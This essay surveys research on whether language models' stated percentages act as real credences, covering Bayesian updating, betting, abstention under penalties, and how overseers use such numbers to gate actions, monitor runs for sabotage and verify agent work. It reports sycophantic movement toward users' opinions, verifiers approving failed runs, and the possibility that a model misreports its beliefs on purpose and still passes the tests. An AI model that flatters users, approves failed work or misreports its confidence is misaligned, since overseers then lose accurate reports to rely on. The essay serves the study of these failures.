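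The wording of the question also changed how much weight a source's statement carried. After a source had stated the probability of heads, Llama 3.1 8B didn't revise its expected number of heads in 100 tosses when given new evidence. When asked about the next toss, it did revise its answer, and the source's statement carried as much weight as 54 tosses.

The researchers suggest that these models don't store how much evidence is behind an answer but work it out again from the text each time. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the counts and added the new tosses, and they gave both the summary and the record weights between 58 and 67. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the record.

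The freezer's 20% could likewise come from a repairer's records of 200 breakdowns or from a hunch. A user who sees only the 20% can't tell how far it should move when the cleaner is mentioned. The results also weaken the idea that one stable credence lies behind a model's replies, at least when the model doesn't reason, because the same evidence had a different weight depending on how the prompt presented it. An endorsement score could behave this way, but so could the credence of someone who loses track of how much evidence they have seen.

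### A user's opinion as evidence

Suppose the user adds, "I believe somebody pulled the plug." Users may have seen the room, so they could be more likely to say this when it is true than when it is false. If they are twice as likely, the odds double from 3:4 to 3:2, and the model should move from 43% to 60%. A rise in the percentage therefore isn't enough to show sycophancy, which researchers define as agreeing with a user more than the evidence justifies.

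In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by changing whose opinion appeared in the prompt. They asked models for percentages about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether it was acceptable in a particular country. In the first condition, the prompt contained no opinion. In the second, a person with a common first name believed the outcome would occur, and in the third, "I" replaced the name. If a model treats both opinions as equally good evidence, it should give the same percentage in the second and third conditions.

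The table shows the change in log odds. The last column converts the second change into a percentage for a claim that stood at 43% after the named person's opinion.

| Model | Change after a named person's opinion | Further change when the opinion is the user's | A claim at 43% would move to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 52% |
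| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 45% |

The two Llama models' percentages hardly changed in response to a named person but changed a lot in response to the user. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern, which looks much more like a response to testimony.

The comparison isn't perfect, because a user may know more than a stranger. The word of a user standing beside the freezer deserves more weight than that of someone who has only heard about it. But the conversations and moral dilemmas in these tasks came from existing datasets, so users had little chance to know anything extra. That makes the extra movement in the percentages hard to justify as a response to evidence.

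Atwell and colleagues' second measure is less convincing. They asked each model for its prior and likelihoods, calculated the posterior, and checked whether the user's opinion moved the stated percentage further from that posterior. But the calculation leaves out the user's opinion, so raising the percentage towards the user's view counts as an error if it was already above the posterior, and as an improvement if it was below.

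In the baseline prompts, which included nobody's opinion, the stated posteriors typically differed from the calculated ones by 20 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model. Most of the error therefore has nothing to do with pleasing a user.

Training can change how much a model's answers depend on whose opinion it is given. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the replies that best matched Bayes' rule. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, while the effect of a named person's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. After training, opinions still shifted the model's answers a lot, but the two sources had more similar effects.

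A stronger test would vary what the user could know. The model's percentage should move more if the user was present at the event than if the user is guessing. It shouldn't move at all if the user's opinion rests only on facts already in the prompt, because that would count those facts twice. Repeating the opinion without new reasons shouldn't move it much. A model whose percentage moves equally in every case is responding to just the fact that the user holds the opinion.

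### Poor inference or endorsement

If a model has a credence but updates it badly, help with the calculation should improve the update. Reasoning brought the protein probabilities close to the exact answers and led the models to give weight to the coin tosses again, so the failures without reasoning look like poor inference. But reasoning may instead have made the models switch from rating claims to calculating probabilities, which is hard to rule out when the prompt is full of numbers.

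Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, found more direct evidence that a model can have useful graded beliefs and fail to use them. Their task gives a model five rounds to learn what a user cares about. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. They trained one version of Gemma 2 9B on the choices of an ideal Bayesian assistant and another on the flights the user actually preferred. The first version matched the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, and the second 69%.

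The researchers used probes to read each model's beliefs about the user's preferences, then calculated which flight those beliefs favored. The first model's recommendations were about as good as its beliefs allowed. The second model's recommendations didn't use all the information in its beliefs, so its errors came partly from the step between belief and choice. Someone who tested only the recommendations would have attributed those errors to its beliefs. The experiment didn't involve stated percentages, but a model could similarly lose information between forming a belief and writing a number.

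Other failures are harder to explain as bad arithmetic. If a percentage stayed at 75% while the prior went from 5% to 80%, it would be measuring support. If the percentages for all three freezer explanations rose when the model was told that the food inside had thawed, they would be measuring fit, since the three probabilities can't all rise.

The extra movement towards a user's opinion also suggests that the percentage is an endorsement score, since the evidence is almost the same whoever holds the opinion. But the model's credence could stay the same while the percentage it reports moves closer to the user's opinion. Researchers could check this by asking the model to make a decision that depends on the claim, where it has no reason to please the user. Updates that are merely too small don't favor either reading, because a model that changes its credence cautiously and a model that rates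 its endorsement on a coarse scale would both produce them.

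## Testing whether bets and decisions match the percentage

Betting is the classic test of credence because a wrong percentage can lose the bettor money, and because researchers don't have to trust what the model writes. If a model's credence in a claim is the highest price it would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, researchers can find that credence by offering tickets at different prices.

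The test doesn't need tickets. A model that answers a question when it could have declined is betting that its answer is right.

### When to answer and when to abstain

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. If a model's credence in its answer is c, its expected score from answering is

c × 1 − (1 − c) × λ = c(1 + λ) − λ

The expected score from answering is above zero when c is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 10/11, so the model should answer only if its confidence is above about 91%. At 86%, its expected score from answering would be 0.86 − 0.14 × 10 = −0.54, so abstaining is better. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

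Most tests of language models score an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating in the instructions a confidence threshold above which a guess is worthwhile.

### Beliefs and values

A choice depends on values as well as beliefs. Someone may order a new refrigerator compressor because they dread losing the food, even if they think it only fairly likely that the old one broke. A model's choices in a simulated bet may not depend on how much it would win.

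Suppose a model values giving the user an answer, right or wrong, as much as h points. It should then answer when

c > (λ − h) / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10 and h = 3, the threshold for answering falls from 91% to 64%. If this model states 70% and answers, it looks irrational to someone who counts only the official points, but it may be acting sensibly on a credence of 0.7.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by varying the penalty. At a penalty of 100, the same model should answer only above 96%. If the points influence a model's choices at all, it should abstain more as the penalty rises, unless it is nearly certain of every answer. If its behavior doesn't change, the points probably don't influence its choices, and those choices reveal little about what it believes.

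### Raising the penalty for errors

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In this test, called RiskEval, they told each model the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and asked for its best answer and a numerical confidence. They raised the penalty for wrong answers in steps to 100 points.

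The models answered nearly every question, even at the highest penalties, and their average stated confidence hardly changed. In a second version, the prompt included an instruction to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain, but this made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues also measured policy consistency, the share of decisions that match the λ/(1 + λ) rule applied to the model's own stated confidence. They then calculated what each model would have scored if an outside program had applied the rule for it. The table shows results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 + λ so they can be compared across penalties.

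| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score, model's own decisions | Score, outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | 18% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

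The outside rule raised every model's score, but even with it, none of the ten models reached 0 on this exam, which is what a program that always abstains would score. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering fewer questions rather than from picking out the right answers. On GPQA Diamond, three models with the rule scored slightly above 0, the best at 0.007.

High policy consistency can also result from saturation, since a model that writes 100% every time and answers every question follows the rule perfectly. On the mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick stated 99.9% confidence on average, and 99.4% of its decisions were consistent. GPT-5 nano stated 81% on average for the same problems and only 2% of its decisions were consistent, yet it scored slightly better by answering than it would have by following the rule. Its percentages understated its accuracy, and its decisions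 fit that accuracy better.

The models' stated confidence stayed flat when the penalty for wrong answers increased. We would expect this of a credence, since a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. A score for readiness to commit should fall as the penalty grows, but the models' actual readiness to answer hardly fell either, so this result is compatible with both readings.

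*BAS* proposes a measure of how useful a model's stated confidence is to a decision-maker, whether or not the model itself acts on it. The measure is based on how many points someone would earn by using that confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain, across a range of risk thresholds.

### Bets against the stated percentage

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared models' confidence with simulated bets. They first checked that the models understood betting. In one version, a market priced heads at 25 cents for a fair coin, and the model had $100. If its goal was to maximize expected money, it should spend everything on heads, since 400 tickets with a 50% chance of paying $1 each are worth $200 on average. If its goal was to maximize the expected logarithm of its money, which makes large losses hurt more, it should bet the fraction

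(credence − price) / (1 − price) = (0.5 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 1/3

GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models bet exactly the right amount in every version. Of the seven models, only Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side.

The size of a bet is hard to interpret without knowing the bettor's goal. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) suggests using stakes in a fictional currency as a separate measure of a model's confidence. But at even odds, a model that maximized its expected winnings would bet everything whenever its credence was above 50%. A medium-sized stake would reflect caution as well as confidence.

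In the main experiment, Pal and colleagues asked each model for its confidence on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed it the market's probability and had it bet. Interpreting a bet's direction requires fewer assumptions than interpreting its size, because a bettor who wants more money and doesn't enjoy risk should never take the side that looks overpriced. Each model bet in the direction implied by its confidence at most 79% of the time, and several, including the GPT models, bet the other way more often than not. A model usually chose the same side under both goals, so the bets weren't random.

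The market's probability was new evidence, so the models may have revised their estimates before betting. That could explain small bets, but it doesn't easily explain bets in the wrong direction. Suppose a model gives an event 60%, is shown a market price of 80 cents and raises its estimate to 75%. It should still bet against the event, because 75% is below the 80% implied by the price.

A model could take the wrong side of a bet by backing whichever outcome it thinks is more likely, regardless of the price. With a credence of 60%, it would pay 80 cents for a ticket worth 60 cents on average. We would expect a model that had only endorsement scores to bet this way. The coin test can't rule out this behavior, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. The Metaculus results don't establish that the models bet this way, but researchers could test for it by varying only the price of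 a bet on the same event.

Pal and colleagues also gave models trivia questions and a search tool to use if they were unsure. Since nobody knows how unsure a model should be before it searches, they tested only whether models searched more often as their confidence fell. Most models showed this pattern moderately well, but Mistral Small's stated confidence had almost no relationship with its searches. Across all the experiments, including one where a user disputed the model's answer, consistency between confidence and action had an average correlation of only 0.17 with calibration. A well-calibrated percentage can therefore be a poor guide to what the model will do.

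They suggest that the methods for measuring confidence may miss the belief a model acts on, or that the model may have no fixed belief to act on. They think both explanations probably contribute.

A model can also have useful information and fail to act on it well. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models play repeated games against an opponent who chose between two moves with fixed probabilities. They used a probe to read an estimate of those probabilities from each model's internal activity. In about 95% of games, the best reply to that estimate had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. The models also failed to make the best use of the estimates they stated in words. Part of the loss came from a preference for one of the letters that labeled the moves, which is unrelated to beliefs about the opponent or the goal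 of scoring points. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) finds that stated beliefs and moves can also disagree in a chess variant with hidden information.

### Tests that allow for any values

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents tests that don't require researchers to know what a model values. The main idea is that if a percentage fully reports a model's belief, then also knowing the model's action should not help predict the outcome any better.

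Suppose a model gives 70% for a faulty compressor in each of 100 breakdowns, and the compressor is at fault in 70 of them. The percentages are perfectly calibrated. In separate conversations about the same breakdowns, the model recommends a new compressor in 50 cases. If the compressor is at fault in 45 of those cases but only 25 of the others, the model is acting as if it can tell the two groups apart, and its recommendations contain information that the percentages left out.

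This test works whatever the model values, because the facts of a case should affect a rational choice only by affecting the chooser's belief. If 70% fully described the model's belief about each of two cases, the model would have no reason to treat them differently. It might still choose differently by chance, but those differences wouldn't depend on which compressors were broken.

The argument assumes that the model's preferences depend only on the action and the outcome. A model that favors replacing old machines would recommend new compressors more often for old freezers. Because old compressors break more often, its recommendations would contain extra information about breakdowns even if it reported its percentages honestly. Yamin and colleagues count such a preference as part of the belief, because behavior alone can't distinguish the two.

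Their other test checks whether, as the percentage rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are worth more if the claim is true. A program searches for any set of values that would make the observed shifts go in the right direction, and the model fails if none exists.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and the smaller Llama 4 Scout. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. Each model estimated the probability of a condition in one conversation and decided in another whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

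In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's action gave information about the patient's true condition that its percentage didn't. Predicting the condition from both the percentage and the action, rather than the percentage alone, reduced the error by an average of 15% for Llama, but only 5% to 6% for the other three models. The models did better on the test of order. Their choices clearly shifted in the right order in nine combinations, and clearly broke the rule only for Llama on the fever task.

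Passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model believes its percentages. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs on purpose and still pass.

The tests also can't check the scale of a model's percentages, because they make no assumptions about values. If the percentages pass, their squares pass too, since squaring keeps the order and loses no information. A good enough rating could therefore pass as easily as a probability.

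Nor do the tests check coherence. Models that did well on them didn't necessarily satisfy the martingale property, which the researchers tested separately.

### One belief behind 16 answers

Researchers need decisions with known thresholds to test the scale. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether one inferred degree of belief could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. Interpretationists would count successful predictions as evidence that the model has beliefs.

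They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- In the medical cases, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease.
- In the game cases, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players have hidden roles, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf.
- In the scientific cases, it judged which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

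For every case, the model gave 16 outputs in response to separate prompts. One was a numerical probability, and two were choices from five categories of likelihood. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One of these was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 set a threshold in three different ways:

| Threshold stated directly | Bet | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
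| Act if the probability is at least 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | Missing a true case costs 2 times as much as a false alarm |
| At least 20% | Win 4 or lose 1 | 4 times as much |
| At least 10% | Win 9 or lose 1 | 9 times as much |
| At least 5% | Win 19 or lose 1 | 19 times as much |

Each row describes the same decision for a model that maximizes its expected score. A bet that wins r points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1), which is 20% for r = 4.

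Smolin and Wilder's statistical model assigns a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, to each case. The stated probability varies around z, so z is on the scale of the model's own percentages. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is equivalent to

odds of acting = (odds of z / odds of τ)^β

where τ is the threshold at which the model acts half the time, and β is how sharply its behavior changes there. Suppose τ is 20%, or odds of 1:4, and β is 2. If z is one-third, its odds are 1:2, twice those of the threshold, so the odds of acting are 2² = 4 to 1, or 80%. If z is one-ninth, its odds are half those of the threshold, and the model acts 20% of the time. With a much larger β, it would almost always act above 20% and almost never below.

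The researchers fitted τ and β on some cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three probability judgments to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the judgments. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which extends AUROC to outputs with more than two values.

For the most capable of the nine models, the concordance index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. Weaker models were much less predictable, and the fit generally improved with capability. Using two numbers for the hidden state instead of one didn't improve the predictions, so there was no sign that the answers depended on a second quantity, such as a separate readiness to act.

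Smolin and Wilder also tested the statistical model in unfamiliar settings. They fitted it on two ways of setting the threshold and tested it on the third, or fitted it on two domains and tested it on the other. Predictions for the best language models remained accurate, with AUROCs close to 1, but those for weaker models became much worse.

The stated percentage did well as a measure of z. For the best models, it alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance (concordance index above chance) that the researchers got from using all the other outputs. For weaker models, it was a considerably worse summary.

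These results are the best evidence so far that a strong model's stated percentage works like a credence in its decisions. But the researchers prompted the model to reason before every output, so it could have estimated a probability afresh each time and compared it with the threshold, without having a stored belief. Their follow-up suggests that this reasoning affects the estimates. When Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 gave several estimates for the same case, about half the variation depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the estimate.

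Each case also involved only one claim, so the study didn't test additivity. A model could bet in line with its percentage for each of the three freezer explanations and still lose money no matter what had happened.

### A graded belief without a probability scale

Smolin and Wilder also compared each model's fitted threshold τ with the one in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they show in detail, came closest to following the instructions in all three versions. Qwen3 32B was less accurate, and Gemma 3 4B the least. The weaker models also had different thresholds for decisions that should have been equivalent and often needed a higher z to accept a bet.

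Suppose a weak model is told to act once the probability reaches 20%, but typically doesn't act until it states 30%. When it is offered a bet with the same threshold, it typically doesn't take the bet until it states 45%. In both versions it acts more often when it states a higher percentage, so its behavior still depends on one quantity. But no single reading of "30%" fits everything it does. Smolin and Wilder conclude that such models can have degrees of belief without necessarily holding them as probabilities.

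The weaker models seem to have something between a credence and a mere rating. It guides many decisions but has no fixed numerical scale. A credence of 0.3 means the same thing in every decision, whether the prompt mentions a bet, a cost or a threshold, while a mere rating might describe how good a claim sounds and have no effect on decisions.

The problem of unknown values also applies here, though to a lesser extent. A model might use a higher threshold for bets because it is averse to risk, even if its beliefs are on a probability scale. Smolin and Wilder allow for this and don't call the difference irrational. Risk aversion is a less natural explanation when the model also misapplies a threshold stated in the prompt, since the prompt sets that threshold regardless of the model's attitude to risk.

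### Why the two results differ

RiskEval found that models ignored large penalties, while Smolin and Wilder found that strong models adjusted their decisions to the stakes. Part of the difference may come from the models. RiskEval used mostly small or inexpensive ones from 2025, such as GPT-5 nano, and GPT-5.6 Terra is newer and stronger. But we can't tell from these two studies, even though both tested DeepSeek V3.2, because their tasks were so different.

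The two studies also measured success differently. Smolin and Wilder's main test estimates a separate threshold for each kind of decision, so a model's decisions would still be predictable if it always used the wrong threshold. RiskEval would count many of those decisions as inconsistent. Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts which answers a model will withhold is also compatible with a wrong threshold, because a model can withhold its least confident answers and still set the cut-off too high or too low.

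The range of the thresholds matters too. Smolin and Wilder's thresholds were all between 5% and 33.3%, whereas RiskEval's large penalties required models to distinguish a confidence of 85% from one of 91% or 99%. Models' stated percentages for their own answers often bunch together at the high end of the scale.

Abstaining may also differ from other choices. In RiskEval, it meant not answering after a prompt that asked for the model's best answer, whereas both options in Smolin and Wilder's study were ordinary answers to the user's question. Models trained and tested mainly on giving right answers may have a strong habit of answering.

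Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found evidence for such a habit in 12 versions of small open models. The prompt told the models to abstain if their probability of being right was below a threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%. With that line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than 1 percentage point.

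Moon then removed the need for a model to form its own belief about whether its answer was correct. The prompt showed the model its answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The 12 models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. A failure to abstain is therefore weak evidence about a model's credences, because these models also failed to abstain when they were given the probability.

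Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, so they could apply a threshold to a supplied probability to some extent. But when they had to judge their own answers without a supplied probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstentions by only about 3 points.

Clearer steps may help models act in line with their stated confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the prompt told models to choose an answer, rate their confidence, and give the answer only if the rating was above a stated threshold. Moon reports that large models in that study abstained more as the threshold rose, though GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was 10%.

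The kind of incentive may also matter. According to Moon, *I-CALM* (2026) found that models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors, and RiskEval offered no such reward. Moon's own prompts did reward abstaining, and the reward grew with the threshold, but the models hardly responded to its size. Moon suggests that the presence of a reward may matter more than its size.

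A direct comparison of bets and abstentions would test one strong model on the same difficult questions in two ways. In one, the model could answer or abstain, with a stated penalty for wrong answers. In the other, it would be shown its own answer and could accept or decline a bet with the same payoffs. If the bets followed its stated percentages but the abstentions didn't, the model would have a usable degree of belief and a separate reluctance to leave questions unanswered. If neither followed them, there would be little reason to treat the stated percentage as the credence on which the model acts.

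## Using stated percentages to oversee AI systems

People who oversee AI systems can use stated percentages to decide which of 500 answers to check first, as long as the percentages tend to be lower for wrong answers. The percentages need to be probabilities only when people use them to work out whether checking an answer is worth the effort, because that depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong.

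### Where overseers rely on the number

Stated percentages can help decide when a person should step in. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a gate that acts on answers scored above a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. The threshold depends on how accurate the automated answers must be, so any score that ranks answers well is enough. *LoMASA* (2026), a system that helps sales staff prepare quotes, also sets its thresholds for a target error rate, with a person as the final stage. It uses token probabilities, and the paper cites evidence that stated percentages tend to be overconfident.

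Other gates weigh costs. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) considers content moderation, where a missed mistake has one cost and a human review another. If an answer is right with probability *p* and reviewers catch every mistake, a review is worthwhile when

1 − p > cost of a review / cost of a missed mistake

If a review costs $10 and a mistake costs $500, the overseer should escalate whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 2%. This rule requires a probability. The paper trains a second model to estimate that probability, *p*, from the first model's stated confidence and other signals, rather than using the stated confidence directly.

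Leaving the decision to the model is riskier than having an outside program apply the rule. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) finds that models take stated costs into account only when they use extended reasoning.

Overseers also have models grade other models' work. Choosing the better of two answers requires only a ranking, but treating a grade of 90 as a 90% chance of success requires the grade to be a probability. Some grades combine how often a behavior occurs with how strong it is. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, gives scores that another model assigned to about 2,400 test conversations for traits such as internal conflict. Lower scores mean a lower "rate or intensity" of the behavior, so a higher average could mean that the behavior became more common or more extreme.

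A monitor is a model that scores each run of another AI system by how suspicious the system's actions look. If reviewers can check 50 runs a day and start with the highest scores, they are using the scores as ratings. But a score of 95 may not mean a 95% chance of sabotage. Suppose 1 in 1,000 runs involves sabotage, and the monitor gives a score of 95 or higher to 99% of those runs and to 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 runs, 99 sabotaged and 999 harmless ones would score that high, so only about 9% of the high-scoring runs would involve sabotage.

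Finally, an overseer may ask a model for a percentage on a question about itself, such as whether it would break a rule or is conscious. An overseer who treats the answer as the model's opinion assumes the credence reading, and one who treats it as evidence about the model also assumes that the opinion depends on the facts about the model.

### What each reading permits

| What the tests support | What an overseer can do | What remains unjustified |
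|---|---|---|
| A rating | Review the lowest-rated answers first, or choose a cut-off using checked cases of the same kind | Treating a 90 as equally reliable on every subject |
| A hit rate for one kind of case | Estimate how many accepted answers are wrong, or apply a cost rule to cases of that kind | Combining percentages for different claims about one case |
| A coherent probability that also matches hit rates | Add the probabilities of rival claims, multiply the probability of each step given the earlier ones, or update with Bayes' rule | Assuming that the steps are independent |

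A rating can support a strong guarantee if the overseer has enough checked cases. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses one set of questions to convert stated percentages to hit rates, then sets a threshold below which questions go to a person. It measures coverage, the share of questions the model answers alone, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If 400 of 1,000 answers clear the threshold and 12 of those 400 are wrong, coverage is 40% and risk is 3%.

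The paper adds a certificate that accounts for the limited number of cases checked. In the simplest calculation, an overseer who fixed the threshold in advance would need 149 accepted answers with no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, and 2,995 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. Either guarantee covers only new cases that resemble the checked ones.

### Ten steps at 95%

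Suppose an agent plans to move a laboratory's records to a new server in ten steps and writes "95%" beside each. If these are accurate probabilities and the steps are independent, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But if steps rated 95% succeed only 80% of the time, the plan's chance of success is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so a 15-point overestimate for each step produces a 49-point overestimate for the plan.

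Good calibration wouldn't be enough to justify the 60%, because that figure also assumes that the ten steps succeed or fail independently. If one wrong password would make every step fail, the plan could have a 95% chance of success. If no two steps ever fail together, its chance is only 50%. The expected number of failed steps doesn't depend on independence, so an overseer can calculate it by adding the steps' chances of failure. The total is 0.5 if each step has a 95% chance of success, or 2 if each has an 80% chance.

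An overseer who has only ratings can check how often similar ten-step plans have succeeded. The ratings of individual steps may still help the overseer choose which step to inspect first.

### Asking "safe?" and "unsafe?"

Suppose the agent wants to delete the files on the old server, and a rule requires a person to review any action with more than a 2% chance of harm. The model writes 99% when asked for the probability that the deletion is safe. This implies a 1% chance of harm, so the deletion goes ahead without review. But when asked in a separate conversation for the probability that the deletion is unsafe, the model writes 5%, so a person has to review the deletion first.

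The two answers sum to 104%. The 4-point excess is small compared with the average gap of 12 points for Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities in the negation test, but it is twice the 2% threshold. Averaging the two implied chances of harm gives 3%, which makes the decision consistent but doesn't show that 3% is correct. A cautious overseer could ask both questions and escalate if either answer implies more than a 2% chance of harm, though this requires an extra request for each action.

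A model that writes only multiples of 5 can't report a 2% chance of harm, so the rule stops every action except those the model rates 0% unsafe.

Questions can influence a model just by naming one possible answer. *FramingQA* (2026) covers law, medicine, finance and robotics, and finds that models give inconsistent answers about the same fact depending on whether the question names the correct answer or a wrong one.

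The wording of a percentage can also affect the advice another model gives based on it. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) studies this with prompts such as one about investing $8,000 of a person's $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. One version gives a 60% chance that the investment will turn out well, and another gives a 40% chance that it won't. A model that treated the numbers as probabilities would give the same advice in both cases.

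### Verifiers that approve failed work

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested models as verifiers, which judge whether an AI agent has completed a task. The verifiers saw the screenshots and actions from about 1,300 runs on websites and desktop computers, and the researchers compared the verifiers' verdicts with those of scripts that checked the outcome.

All 14 verifiers approved too many failed runs, a tendency the researchers call agreement bias. GPT-5 with reasoning flagged 78% of the failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning flagged 55%, and Gemini 2.5 Lite flagged 34%. In one failed run, an agent told to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind put one in the cart without comparing prices and never checked out, but verifiers approved the run.

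The chance that an approval is correct also depends on how often the agent succeeds. On the website tasks, where the agent succeeded 47% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 90% of the successful runs and 53% of the failed ones, so about 60% of its approvals were correct. On the desktop tasks, where the agent succeeded 22% of the time, only about 43% of Gemini's approvals were correct, even though it rejected a larger share of the failed runs.

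Asking for several verdicts and taking the majority barely helped. On failed website runs, a sampled verdict was right only 48% of the time, and a majority vote mostly reinforces whichever verdict is more common. The bias was worse with yes-or-no verdicts than with a scale that included "partial success".

Andrade and colleagues also asked the verifier for a confidence score from 1 to 10, and 74% of the scores were in the top tenth of the scale. They then recalibrated the scores with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to success rates. This moved those top scores to between 0.5 and 0.6, so the verifier's highest ratings corresponded to little more than an even chance of success. The AUROC stayed at 0.65, and the share of failures caught rose only from 37% to 40%.

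Changing the procedure helped more. The verifier first described what a successful run should look like, without seeing what the agent had done, and then judged the run against that description. With this procedure, GPT-5 flagged 87% of the failures and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 76%. In the test with confidence scores, the AUROC rose to 0.74, but the share of successful runs the verifier approved fell from 92% to 82%.

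These results suggest that a verifier's score partly measures how acceptable a run looks. They don't show a general preference for saying "yes", and Braun found no such preference in English legal questions. A verifier can also miss a detail in a screenshot and sincerely but mistakenly believe that the run succeeded. But missed details can't explain the whole bias, because the verifiers caught more failures after writing down what to look for.

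### Changing the grading scale

If a grade measures a fixed quantity, a 4 on a 0–5 scale should become an 80 on a 0–100 scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) with six model judges and scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They allowed fractions on every scale, so the shorter scales didn't force the judges to round.

The intraclass correlation measures how closely sets of scores agree. It is 1 when scores match exactly and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one set is consistently higher. After conversion to a common range, each judge's scores on the three scales had an average intraclass correlation of 0.949 for the toxicity of texts, but only 0.740 for the quality of open-ended answers. For Mistral 7B, the correlation for answer quality was 0.479. The judges ran at a temperature of 1, so random variation may explain some of the disagreement.

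The choice of scale also affected agreement with people. Twelve graduate students graded 150 items, and the models' average grades agreed with theirs at 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale. These differences are modest, and for open-ended answers agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale. The results therefore support retuning a cut-off after changing the scale more strongly than they support using 0–5 everywhere.

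### A short test routine

Before using a stated percentage as a probability, an overseer can run five tests on cases like those the system will handle. For the deletion of the old files, they could be:

1. **Negation:** Ask how probable it is that the deletion is safe, then how probable it is that it is unsafe. The answers should sum to 100%.
2. **Partition:** Ask about a harmful deletion of files that have a backup, and about one of files that have none. The two answers should sum to the percentage for "unsafe".
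3. **Paraphrase:** Ask the original question in three other wordings, one with an irrelevant remark. The percentage should stay the same.
4. **Update:** Ask how probable it is that somebody opened the files this month. Then ask about safety twice more, once after stating that somebody did and once after stating that nobody did. The average of these two answers, weighted by the first, should equal the original percentage.
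5. **Decision:** Give the model four different pairs of costs for a review and a mistake, and have it choose whether to proceed. It should switch to a review where its own percentage implies that it should.

That makes 14 requests per case, each in a separate conversation. 200 cases take 2,800 requests, or several times as many if the overseer averages repeated replies. A person must also find out what happened in each case, because a model can pass all five tests with coherent but wrong numbers. At ten minutes a case, that takes about 33 hours. The overseer needs to repeat the routine whenever the model, the prompt or the scale changes.

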